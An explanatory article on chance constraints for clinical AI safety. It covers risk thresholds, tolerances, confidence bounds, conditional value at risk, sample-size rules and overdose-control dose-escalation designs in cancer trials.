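# Chance constraints for clinical AI safety: bounding the probability that a risk exceeds a threshold

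## What a chance constraint says and what has to be specified

A chance constraint is a requirement that an unwanted event has at most a stated probability. Planners and engineers use chance constraints where a limit cannot hold every time, because weather, demand or human biology varies, but where breaches have to stay rare. For safety purposes the form is

P(R > τ) ≤ ε.

R is the risk variable, the quantity to be kept low. The threshold τ (tau) is the value above which R is unacceptable, and the tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest probability of exceeding τ that the requirement permits. The exceedance probability is the true value of P(R > τ), which in practice has to be estimated from data, a model or a simulator.

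Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set the dose of an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Let R be a patient's peak blood level of the drug, and set τ to 20 milligrams per litre and ε to 5% (the figures are invented). The constraint then allows at most one patient in twenty to peak above 20. It treats peaks of 21 and 60 as equal breaches and a peak of 19.9 as acceptable. Equivalently, the 95th percentile of the peak levels must be 20 or lower. In finance, this percentile is called value at risk, and Geng and Xie (2019) point out in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* that a chance constraint on a single quantity limits its value at risk.

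The requirement is trivial to meet on its own, because software that never gives the antibiotic never exceeds the limit. A chance constraint therefore usually comes with an objective, such as curing as many infections as possible, and restricts what the software may do to achieve it.

### Origins in heating oil

Chance constraints come from a scheduling problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) describes how Charnes, Cooper and Symonds set out to plan the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. Their first model treated nature as an opponent in a game, which meant planning against a cold spell chosen to do the most damage. They found that this described weather poorly. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some possible winters would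 have exhausted any stock it could hold, and it had run short several times before. The planners wanted a way to write down a policy that holds "almost all, but not all, the time".

Geng and Xie date the first such program to 1958, and Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, gave the method its general form. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, described it as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits". According to *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach* (2025), they assumed that the random quantities were normally distributed with known means and covariances. Under that assumption, the constraint can be written without a probability. If R is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then P(R > τ) ≤ 5% holds exactly when μ + 1.645σ ≤ τ. For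 the antibiotic with a standard deviation of 3, the average peak would have to be about 15.1 or lower. The calculation depends on the normal distribution being accurate, and a ward that includes a few people with failing kidneys will have more very high levels than that distribution predicts.

Later work dropped the assumption. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) write the constraint as Prob{F > 0} ≤ α. Setting F = R − τ and α = ε gives P(R > τ) ≤ ε. They describe the constraint as a compromise with the stricter requirement that the limit hold for every possible value of the uncertain data, which can be impractical or impossible to meet.

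### The five choices

The formula becomes a testable requirement once we specify the risk variable R, the threshold τ, the tolerance ε, the source of randomness and the confidence level.

Choosing R means specifying what to measure, when, and how. A peak blood level and a 24-hour average are different variables, and a dosing rule can be safe on one and unsafe on the other. Any dosing system has an exceedance probability for each possible threshold τ, and a single pair of threshold and tolerance (τ, ε) checks only one of those probabilities. If τ is 20 and ε is at least 4%, a system that puts 4% of patients above 20 and the same 4% above 60 passes by the same margin as a system that puts 4% above 20 and nobody above 25.

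The mathematics does not determine the threshold or the allowed probability of exceeding it. *CRC-Router* (2026), a proposal for deciding which chest X-ray findings software may settle without a doctor, limits the probability of a wrong automatic decision to a "user-specified" target. That is reasonable for a method, but it leaves the value judgement to whoever installs the software.

The source of randomness is the easiest choice to overlook because it does not appear in the formula. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues noted in 1972 that a chance constraint admits "as many interpretations as does the probability" operator inside it. In the antibiotic case, what a 5% tolerance permits depends on what varies.

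| What varies | What R is | What ε = 5% permits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | One patient's peak blood level | One patient in twenty peaks above the limit |
| Hospitals | The share of a hospital's patients who peak above the limit | One hospital in twenty has too large a share |
| Model outputs | The level that would follow from one proposed dose, for a fixed patient record | One run in twenty on the same record proposes too high a dose |
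| Calibration datasets | The true exceedance probability of the dosing rule that a certifying procedure approves | One dataset in twenty leads to the approval of a rule that breaks its limit |
| Beliefs | The drug's unknown rate of kidney damage | An analyst who has seen the data gives at most a 5% probability to the rate being too high |

Whether a system satisfies a chance constraint can depend on whether the probability is taken over patients or over repeated runs for each patient record. Suppose two dosing systems each treat 1,000 patients. The first overdoses the same 50 people on every run, perhaps because they all have a kidney condition that it handles badly. The second has a 5% chance of overdosing any given patient on any given run. Both have an overall overdose rate of 5%, so both satisfy a 5% limit over patients. If the limit must hold for each patient record over repeated runs,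 the second system still passes, but the first fails because its overdose rate for those 50 people is 100%.

Recent AI papers differ in what the probability ranges over. In *CRC-Router*, it ranges over patients' images. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) fixes one input and takes the probability over the answers a model may generate for it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, conditions on the history observed so far. It uses a joint chance constraint, which requires several components of risk to stay under their bounds at every future step together. Its δ corresponds to ε.

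The denominator of the error rate also matters. *CRC-Router* limits the probability, over all images, that the software accepts a finding and gets it wrong, whereas *Chance-Constrained Inference* limits the probability of an error among accepted answers only. If software accepts 100 cases out of 1,000 and gets 5 of them wrong, the error rate is 0.5% of all cases but 5% of accepted cases.

The confidence level is the remaining choice. Since the exceedance probability is unknown, a tester estimates it from a sample, and samples can mislead. A complete requirement therefore has one probability inside another:

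Pr( P(R > τ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over patients, for example. The outer probability is over the random sampling of the data used for certification, and δ is how often the certifying procedure may be wrong across repeated datasets. Collecting more data makes the certificate more reliable but doesn't change the patients' drug levels.

All of this assumes that the patients in the sample resemble future patients. For cases where they may not, optimisation theory has a stricter version called the ambiguous chance constraint, which must hold for every probability distribution in a stated set. Geng and Xie note that such constraints are generally harder to solve. Someone also has to choose the distributions in the set, which for a medical device amounts to listing the kinds of hospital and patient it must handle.

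### Limits on the average and limits on exceedance

Many safety targets cap an average, which can hide large differences in risk between patients. Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each, and R is now a patient's probability of serious harm from a treatment. In the even clinic, every patient has a 2% risk. In the uneven clinic, 50 patients have a 30% risk and the other 950 have a 0.5% risk.

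The even clinic should expect 20 harmed patients. The uneven clinic should expect 19.75, of whom 15 come from the group of 50. The average risks are 2% and 1.975%, so both clinics meet a 2% cap on average risk, and the uneven clinic would rank slightly ahead on that measure. With a threshold of τ = 10%, the exceedance probability is 0% in the even clinic and 5% in the uneven one. The uneven clinic would therefore fail a tolerance of 1% but just meet a tolerance of 5%.

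An exceedance limit can still allow a lot of total harm. If each of a clinic's 1,000 patients carried a 9.9% risk, the clinic would pass because nobody exceeded 10%, yet it would expect 99 harms, about five times as many as the uneven clinic. An average cap does imply a weak exceedance limit. If the average risk is at most 2%, then at most 20% of patients can carry a risk of 10% or more, because 200 patients at 10% already account for all 20 expected harms that the cap allows. A requirement needs both kinds of limit if it matters both how much harm there is and who bears it.

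The distinction between limiting R's average and limiting the probability that R exceeds a threshold disappears when R can only be 0 or 1, for example when it records whether an answer was wrong. R's average is then the probability of the event, and *Chance-Constrained Inference* uses this identity to rewrite its constraint in terms of averages. The two limits can conflict when R takes a range of values.

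When R varies in size, a chance constraint also doesn't account for how far R exceeds τ. If the risk for the 50 high-risk patients in the uneven clinic rises from 30% to 90%, the exceedance probability stays at 5%, but the expected number of harmed patients rises from about 20 to about 50. Conditional value at risk, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proposed for financial portfolios in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, reflects this change. It is the average of R over its worst ε fraction of cases. At ε = 5%, the worst cases in the uneven clinic are exactly the 50 high-risk patients, so the conditional value at risk rises from 30% to 90%. In the even clinic it is 2%.

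At other tolerances the worst fraction does not line up with a group. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that the correct definition then splits the group. At ε = 10% the worst 100 patients are the 50 at 30% plus any 50 of those at 0.5%, which gives an average of 15.25%. The general formula, in this notation, is

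CVaR = the minimum over c of [ c + (1/ε) · E max(R − c, 0) ].

Putting c = 0.5% into it for the uneven clinic gives 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 × 29.5 = 15.25, as before.

The uneven clinic also shows that a small change in tolerance can make a percentile jump. At ε = 5%, the value at risk, meaning the lowest level that 95% of patients stay at or below, is 0.5%. At ε = 4.9%, it is 30%. Changing the tolerance from one to the other would therefore reverse the verdict for any threshold between 0.5% and 30%. Conditional value at risk changes gradually, from 30% at a tolerance of 5% to about 29.4% at 5.1%.

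A limit on conditional value at risk is stricter than the matching chance constraint. If the worst 5% of cases average 10% or less, then no more than 5% of cases can lie above 10%. With ε = 5% and τ = 10%, the uneven clinic passes the chance constraint but fails the limit on conditional value at risk by a factor of three. Nemirovski and Shapiro use this relationship to replace chance constraints with conservative approximations that are often easier to compute. Geng and Xie report that the general chance-constrained problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time.

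Sarykalin and colleagues point out that conditional value at risk depends on the part of the distribution with the fewest observations, so estimates of it are less stable than estimates of a percentile, and a poorly modelled tail can make it misleading. In a clinic of 1,000 patients, for example, an estimate for the worst 1% is based on ten people. A regulator can also address severity by setting several error thresholds and allowing larger errors less often, as the United States accuracy rule for continuous glucose monitors does.

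### Measured severity and individual risk

The notation hides a difference between the antibiotic example and the two clinics. A laboratory can measure each patient's blood level, so anyone can count how many patients are above 20, but nobody can measure a patient's probability of harm. The patient either suffers the harm or does not. A figure such as 30% comes from looking at other people who share certain chosen characteristics with the patient, and it changes if different characteristics are chosen.

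If nothing distinguishes the 50 vulnerable patients in the uneven clinic from the rest, the best available estimate of risk is 1.975% for everybody, and no patient is above 10%. With a blood test that identifies the 50, the share above 10% is 5%. With a perfect test that reveals exactly who will be harmed, about 20 patients have a risk of 100% and everyone else has a risk of zero, so the share above 10% is about 2%. The patients, their outcomes and the average risk are the same in all three cases. If the tolerance is 3%, though, the clinic passes without a test, fails with the blood test and passes with the perfect one.

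A developer could meet a limit on individual risk by leaving the blood test out of the model, which is a problem for a safety rule.

Dawid (2014) argues in *On Individual Risk* that an individual's risk is defined only relative to a stated body of information, so there is no objective individual risk for a model to estimate. When more information is added about people who had the same risk, their risks spread out but keep the same average. If the world is fully predictable, complete information makes every risk 0 or 1.

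The effect is large in real patients. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews a study by Lemeshow and colleagues that applied two models of death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models performed about equally well by the usual measures, and their predictions differed by only one percentage point on average. But the predictions differed by between 10 and 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common. Stern attributes the disagreement to what philosophers call the reference class problem, which arises because every patient belongs to many groups at once, each with its own death rate. He illustrates it with six patients, three of whom suffer the event. There are nine ways to divide them into a high-risk and a low-risk half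 with identical accuracy, and no patient falls in the same half every time.

*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found a similar instability in English primary care. Individual estimates of cardiovascular risk changed considerably depending on the choice of predictors, the handling of missing data and the treatment of changing disease rates over time. Standard measures of performance across the whole population did not reveal this variation. Extrapolated to England, the findings imply that the choice of model could wrongly label 3.8 million patients as needing statins.

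Even with the same predictors, a model built from a different sample would give different risk estimates. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives him 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model gives 4.7%, which reverses the recommendation. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* calculates, for each patient, the probability that a model built from another sample would put the patient on the other side of the threshold. This noise also affects a chance constraint because it widens the spread of the estimated risks. A noisy model of the even clinic could place some patients above 10% when all of them should be at 2%.

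A tester can check a model's risk estimates against outcomes in a group of patients. If the model assigns a 30% risk to 50 patients, about 15 of them should come to harm, and a count of two would discredit the model. The individual risk R is not fully defined, and a limit on it cannot be tested, until the limit names the facts that define the groups. Dawid suggests that for some purposes a statute could specify which characteristics count.

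### How many cases it takes

Return to a breach that a tester can observe, such as a peak level above 20, and suppose that n independent patients produce none. If the true exceedance probability is p, the chance of seeing no breach is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical statisticians call it the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect.

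Solving for n gives the number of event-free cases needed for a given tolerance. At 95% confidence, a tolerance of 5% requires 59 cases, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. Other confidence levels can be used, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula over the rule of three partly because it allows them. At 99% confidence, the three figures rise to 90, 459 and 4,603.

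If one breach occurs, the required sample size rises by more than half. The tester then solves for the p at which the chance of at most one breach, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), equals 5%. This p is about 4.74/n.

| Tolerance ε | Cases needed with no breach | With one breach | With two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A single breach among 299 patients gives an observed rate of 0.33% and an upper bound of about 1.6%, so the test has not shown that the rate is below 1%. The tester has to fix the number of cases, or the rule for extending the trial, beforehand. Planning for 299 patients and extending to 473, the next column, only after a single breach gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

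The rule bounds the rate of a harm when no events are observed, so it is often of little use for common harms. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who inhaled the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had a liver event, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the investigators expected about 16 such events in these patients regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups.

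A point estimate below ε does not establish that the constraint holds. If the tolerance is 1%, one breach in 200 cases gives an estimate of 0.5%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.35%. A system with a true rate of 2% would have at most one breach in 200 cases about 9% of the time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists confidence bounds on harm rates among its tools, but its worked example relies on a point estimate, accepting a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. If that score were a rate observed in 50 cases, its 95% upper bound would be about 0.29 and the system would fail. With 500 cases, the bound would be about 0.21 and the system would pass.

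The arithmetic also assumes that the system was chosen before the test. When an optimiser chooses a rule using the same cases that certify it, the number of cases needed is far larger. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a formula for a number of samples that is sufficient to guarantee the constraint here, for a well-behaved class of problems. With 200 adjustable quantities, a tolerance of 1% and 99% confidence, it gives 285,063 samples, against 459 for a rule fixed in advance. Fewer may be enough, but the reason for the gap is general. Among very many candidate rules, some will look safe on any given sample by luck. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) has the same difficulty, and its guarantee depends on the estimated probabilities being close to the true ones for all candidate treatment policies at once.

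A confidence bound describes only how often the test would wrongly pass a system, so the figure of 299 event-free cases involves no starting opinion about the rate. A statement of belief does depend on a starting opinion, although the number of cases needed can be nearly the same. An analyst who begins by regarding every possible rate as equally plausible needs 298 event-free cases to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, and an analyst who begins with grounds for suspicion needs more.

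A case also counts as event-free only if an event would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and how long they followed the patients. The cases also have to be independent draws from the population the constraint covers, so ten scans from each of 30 patients cannot replace data from 300 patients. If a requirement has to hold separately in a subgroup, the 299 cases have to come from that subgroup. When the subgroup makes up 5% of patients, a study that recruits without regard to it has to enrol about 6,000 people. If the probability is over hospitals, each hospital is one case. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of hospitals exceed a limit takes 59 randomly chosen hospitals, none of which exceeds it, however many patients each treats.

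## Limiting the probability of overdose in cancer dose-finding trials

Cancer researchers have built chance constraints into dosing rules since 1998. A phase I trial gives a new drug or combination of drugs to people for the first time. The patients usually have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments. Doctors start with a low dose and choose each later dose based on earlier patients' side effects. The aim is to find a dose for the next trials, which test whether the drug works.

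A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect severe enough to stop doctors from raising the dose. Each trial has its own definition. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe a 1999 trial of the drug R115777 that counted the most severe effects on the blood and severe effects elsewhere, apart from hair loss, nausea and vomiting. An effect counted only if it appeared by the third week and the drug was at least a possible cause.

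R(x) is the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity at dose x. The trial's designers choose a target toxicity rate τ, and the maximum tolerated dose M is the dose at which R(M) = τ. If τ = 1/3, one patient in three has a dose-limiting toxicity at the maximum tolerated dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko explain that designers set τ higher when the toxicity is reversible and lower when it threatens life. Dinart, Fraisse and colleagues (2020), in *GUIP1*, give 20% to 33% as the common range for τ, whereas Lee (2023), in *A flexible dose-response modeling framework based on continuous toxicity outcomes*, recommends 1% for a completely new drug.

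The traditional method, the 3+3 design, uses no probability model. Doctors treat patients in groups of three, raise the dose until at least two out of six have a dose-limiting toxicity, and recommend the dose just below (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022, *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*). The *Continual reassessment method* (1990) instead concentrates treatment at the current best estimate of the target dose, M, which can easily be too high. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed escalation with overdose control, which limits the probability that the next dose is above M.

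### From side effects to the next dose

After each patient, the method requires

P( R(x) > τ | data ) ≤ ε,

and the next patient receives the highest dose x that satisfies it. Toxicity rises with dose, by assumption, so R(x) exceeds τ exactly when x exceeds M. The constraint is therefore equivalent to P(M < x | data) ≤ ε. It has no separate δ, because the probability already includes the doubt that comes from having few patients. Oncology papers call ε the feasibility bound and write it as α.

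The probability comes from a model. Babb and colleagues used a two-parameter logistic curve,

R(x) = exp(b₀ + b₁x) / (1 + exp(b₀ + b₁x)), with b₁ > 0.

This curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale, log(R/(1 − R)), with intercept b₀ and slope b₁. The maximum tolerated dose M is the dose at which the toxicity rate is τ, so M = (log(τ/(1 − τ)) − b₀)/b₁. Few doctors have an opinion about b₀ or b₁, so the method describes the same line by two of its points, the toxicity rate τ at dose M and the toxicity rate R₀ at the lowest dose in the trial.

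Before the trial, the prior distribution spreads M evenly over the planned dose range and R₀ evenly between 0 and τ. After each patient, Bayes' theorem updates the weight of every pair (M, R₀). The weight is the pair's prior probability, multiplied by R(x) for every patient who had a toxicity at dose x and by 1 − R(x) for every patient who received dose x without one. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 and summing over R₀ gives the posterior distribution of M. The next dose is the ε-quantile of that distribution, the dose with a fraction ε of the probability below it.

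Babb and colleagues applied the method to the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil, given with fixed doses of two other drugs. The dose range was 140 to 425 milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²), τ was 1/3 and ε was 0.25. The first patient received 140 mg/m², and a toxicity at that dose would have been grounds for stopping the trial. A result without toxicity at the lowest dose changes the estimate of R₀ but leaves M evenly spread over the range, so the second dose is a quarter of the way up, at 140 + 0.25 × 285, or about 211 mg/m².

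*Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) reports one simulated trial with these settings and a true M of 300. The doses after 211 were 243, 261, 276, 290 and 300, and reached 336 for patient 11, who had the first toxicity. Patient 12 received 320.

### Belief about one unknown dose

In that simulated trial, patients 8 to 14 all received doses above 300. The model assigned each dose a 25% probability of being too high, and all seven were too high. The 25% expresses uncertainty about a single number, M, which the model assumes is the same for every patient. A second dose of 211 is therefore an overdose in every trial that reaches that step if M is 165, and in none if M is 400.

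Dinart and colleagues describe ε as the expected proportion of patients who receive more than M. This is correct as an average over many imagined trials whose true values of M follow the prior, but it doesn't describe repeated trials of one drug, where M has a single fixed value.

Patients differ in what they can tolerate. *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* (2025) simulates a population in which each person has their own tolerated dose, so the toxicity rate at a given dose is the share of people whose tolerated dose is lower. A cap on that share is a constraint over patients, and a doctor could meet it by adjusting each person's dose. The basic form of escalation with overdose control does not include this variation. Tighiouart and Rogatko report simulations of two groups of patients with different maximum tolerated doses. Ignoring the difference led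 to more overdoses, while allowing for a difference that did not exist had little downside.

### Choosing ε from a ratio of harms

Unlike most chance constraints, escalation with overdose control has a tolerance, ε, that can be derived from a judgement about harm. Suppose each milligram above M causes 1 − ε units of harm and each milligram below M causes ε units. Let F be the posterior probability that M is below the proposed dose, and consider raising that dose by one milligram. With probability F this adds 1 − ε units of harm, and with probability 1 − F it prevents ε units. The increase reduces expected harm when (1 − ε)F < ε(1 − F), which simplifies to F < ε. The best dose is therefore the one at which F equals ε.

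The penalty for an overdose is then (1 − ε)/ε times the penalty for an underdose of the same size. The ratio is 3 to 1 with ε = 0.25, 9 to 1 with ε = 0.10, and 1 to 1 with ε = 0.50. Someone who thinks an overdose is k times as bad would set ε to 1/(k + 1).

The loss function measures overdoses in milligrams, which can be a poor guide to harm. In one scenario from *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017), giving 50 mg/m² more than the best available dose raises the toxicity rate from 33% to 84%, while in another it raises the rate from 31% to 36%. The loss is the same in both scenarios. The function also considers one patient at a time, so it leaves out the value of what doctors would learn from a dose about treating the next patient.

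The figure of 0.25 goes back at least to the 5-fluorouracil trial, and *U-DESPE* (2025) uses it in a related rule for excluding doses. That rule treats a dose as unsafe when there is a posterior probability of 25% or more that its toxicity rate exceeds 33%. Since toxicity rises with dose, this is nearly the same constraint with τ = 0.33 and ε = 0.25, and the 3 to 1 reading still applies. However, 33% is the top of an acceptable range that starts at 20%, whereas the 5-fluorouracil trial aimed for a rate of one third. The later rule may not have taken 0.25 from the earlier trial, and other designers have chosen different values. The R115777 trial began at 0.30, which Tighiouart and Rogatko call a compromise between the drug's therapeutic and toxic effects. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) uses 0.05, which implies a ratio of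 19 to 1. So 0.25 looks like a convention with a reasonable interpretation, and a team that adopts it should check that it accepts the 3 to 1 ratio.

The same kind of rule can have a much larger tolerance. *A flexible design for advanced Phase I/II clinical trials* (Mozgunov and Jaki, 2019) excludes a treatment when the posterior probability of excessive toxicity reaches a limit, which starts at 95% and falls as patients accumulate on that treatment. The table gives the posterior probability, after three patients, that a dose's toxicity rate exceeds one third, ignoring results at other doses. Under the first prior, all toxicity rates are equally plausible. The second, from *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025), puts most of its weight on rates near 0 and 100%, so the first few results override it.

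| Toxicities among three patients | Even prior | Prior weighted towards 0 and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 59% | 45% |
| 2 | 89% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.9% |

Under either prior, a tolerance of 25% excludes the dose after one toxicity in three patients, while a tolerance of 95% would allow it even after two. The lenient 95% limit makes sense for avoiding the loss of a treatment on little evidence, provided another part of the design keeps doses cautious. The table also shows that the choice of prior can change the decision at this stage. After three patients without a toxicity, a tolerance of 10% would exclude the dose under the even prior but allow it under the other.

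### Loosening the tolerance during a trial

If ε is fixed at 0.25, doses stay below the posterior median of M throughout the trial. Designers have often raised ε towards 0.50 as results come in, arguing that a large overdose becomes less likely as uncertainty about M falls. In the R115777 trial, ε rose from 0.30 to 0.50. After 33 patients, the next dose was the posterior median, 328 mg/m², and the 95% interval for M was 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m².

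That interval still covered about 70% of the original range of 60 to 600. The usual argument is also incomplete because a narrower posterior brings its 25% quantile closer to its median without any change in ε. Raising ε to 0.50 also removes the extra weight on overdoses. There can be good reasons to do this, such as a more accurate final recommendation, but designers should defend it as a change in values as well as a response to data.

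Raising ε can also produce a higher dose immediately after a toxicity. A toxicity shifts the posterior for M towards lower doses, which lowers all of its quantiles. If ε rises at the same time, the design uses a higher quantile, which can raise the dose by more than the shift in the posterior lowers it. Statisticians call a design coherent if it never raises the dose immediately after a toxicity and never lowers it immediately after a patient without one.

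Wheeler calculated how much ε must increase for the dose to rise after a toxicity. In the simulated trial above, patient 11 had a toxicity at 336, and keeping ε at 0.25 lowered the next dose to 320. Raising ε to 0.34 would have given patient 12 a dose above 336. After patient 24 had a toxicity at 260, raising ε to 0.30 would have been enough, because each result changes the posterior less as data accumulate. Actual trials have used steps of 0.04 or 0.05. With a strong prior, a small increase is enough earlier in the trial. When Wheeler used priors equivalent to ten patients' data, the required ε averaged 0.30 by patient 10.

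Wheeler and colleagues proposed a schedule that counts only patients without a toxicity. In a trial of N patients, the tolerance for the next patient is

ε = min{ 0.50, ε₀ + (0.50 − ε₀) × s/S },

where ε₀ is the starting tolerance, s is the number of toxicity-free patients after the first, and S = (N/2 − 1)(1 − τ). For 40 patients and τ = 1/3, S is about 12.7. Starting from 0.25, each toxicity-free patient adds about 0.02, and ε reaches 0.50 halfway through the trial on average. After a toxicity ε stays where it was. At a fixed ε a toxicity can't raise the dose, so the design is coherent.

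They compared this rule with four others in the 5-fluorouracil setting, simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each rule in each of ten scenarios. Across the scenarios, M ranged from 165 to 400 mg/m² and the curves varied in steepness. They repeated the comparison with six fixed dose levels from 150 to 400 mg/m².

| Schedule | Starting ε | Change during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.25 | None |
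| Tighiouart and Rogatko | 0.25 | Rises by 0.05 for each of patients 10 to 14, then stays at 0.50 |
| Hybrid | 0.10 or 0.25 | Rises in equal steps to 0.50 at patient 21 |
| Escalation in the absence of toxicity | 0.10 | Rises by 0.05 after each patient without a toxicity |
| Toxicity-dependent | 0.10 or 0.25 | Follows the formula above |

The dose rarely increased after a toxicity. With a continuous range of doses, the Tighiouart and Rogatko schedule produced 5 to 21 such dose increases per 5,000 increases in ε, depending on the scenario, and the hybrid schedule produced at most 14 per 19,000. The dose rose by 3.5 mg/m² on average and by 11 mg/m² at most. With six fixed dose levels, these increases almost disappeared, but each was a jump of 50 mg/m². The other three schedules had none.

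The fixed schedule caused the fewest toxicities on average but was worse at finding M. Its final recommendation tended to be too low when the trial recommended the next dose in line, and too high when it recommended the posterior median, which can exceed every dose tested. The simulations scored accuracy from 0 for choosing a dose at random to 1 for always choosing the right one. With six dose levels, the schedules that raised ε scored at least 0.90 in five of the ten scenarios, compared with three for the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule also treated the smallest share of patients at M in eight scenarios. It did best in the two where M was the lowest level, treating 66.1% and 40.2% of patients at M.

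Coherence had only a small drawback. The hybrid schedule starting at 0.25 treated only 0.2% to 1% more patients at M than the toxicity-dependent schedule with the same start. The problem that coherence prevents was also rare, so the main reason to use the new rule is doctors' trust. A doctor who has just seen a severe reaction is unlikely to follow software that recommends a higher dose.

The simulations with six dose levels used the level nearest to the quantile. If that level is above the quantile, the posterior probability of an overdose can exceed ε. Rounding down would keep the constraint but result in lower doses.

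### Dependence on the prior and the model

The second dose in the 5-fluorouracil trial depended entirely on the prior. If the designers had set the top of the range at 600 instead of 425, with ε still at 0.25, the second patient would have received 255 mg/m² instead of 211, without any new information about the drug. An upper limit can also be too low. A prior that ends at 425 rules out an M of 500, whatever the patients' results. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe priors that remove the upper limit and link M to R₀, on the reasoning that a high toxicity rate at the lowest dose makes a low M more likely. These priors made simulated trials safer and estimated M about as precisely.

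Lee's simulations show how much the choice of model can matter when ε stays the same. Lee measured toxicity on a continuous scale, with a true M of 50, a target toxicity rate of 10% and ε = 0.05. Each trial had 45 patients in groups of three. The dose could rise by at most 3.5 units per group and could never fall. Lee tested five models on seven true curves, with 100 trials for each combination.

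A one-parameter straight-line model produced no toxicities when the true curve had a square-root shape, but its final doses missed M by 20% on average. With an exponential curve, the same model averaged 5.67 toxicities per trial, more than the 4.5 expected at a 10% rate. Its average error of 10% on that curve corresponds to a final dose of 55, the highest that the cap on increases allowed. The cap, rather than the probability limit, appears to have stopped the escalation. A flexible model that combines many decision trees averaged 0.72 toxicities on the same curve. Every model used the same 5% limit, so how well the limit controlled toxicity depended on the model that calculated the probability.

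Guarantees based on sampling, such as those for chest X-ray triage, do not require a prior, but they need far more cases than a phase I trial has.

### Underdosing and drugs that stop improving with dose

A phase I cancer trial can cause no toxicities and still fail its patients, who are often seriously ill and may get no benefit from a dose well below M. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) gives the guiding principle as avoiding too many doses that are too low to work while preserving safety. In Lee's square-root example, dosing with a two-parameter straight-line model also caused no toxicities, but the final doses missed M by 36%. A chance constraint on overdose doesn't limit underdosing, so a report on such a trial should also state how many patients received too low a dose.

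All of this assumes that a higher dose works better, so patients must accept more toxicity to get more benefit. The assumption suits traditional chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells. Mozgunov and Jaki explain that it can fail for drugs that target a particular molecule, because their benefit may level off or decline as the dose rises while toxicity keeps increasing. They instead look for the dose with the greatest benefit among those with acceptable toxicity.

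The derivation of ε does not hold for such drugs. Suppose a drug's benefit levels off at 200 mg/m² and M is 300 mg/m². The loss function treats a dose of 200 as an underdose of 100, although the patient loses no benefit and has fewer side effects. A ratio of 3 to 1 between overdosing and underdosing then has no clinical meaning, and M is the wrong target however well the trial estimates it. The exceedance limit is still useful as a safety check within a design that also measures benefit.

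### Posterior limits on learned policies

Recent work applies these limits to dosing rules that a computer improves through simulation. Lee's planner simulates the rest of the trial for each candidate dose. It considers only doses whose posterior probability of excessive toxicity is at most ε, and picks the one with the lowest expected total of toxicities, overdoses and final error. Lee proves that, under the same model, the planner does no worse on average than escalation with overdose control if its calculations are exact. The proof does not automatically cover a finite number of simulations. The protocol also forbids lowering the dose, so if new results make the current dose exceed the limit, the next group still receives it and the planner records a breach.

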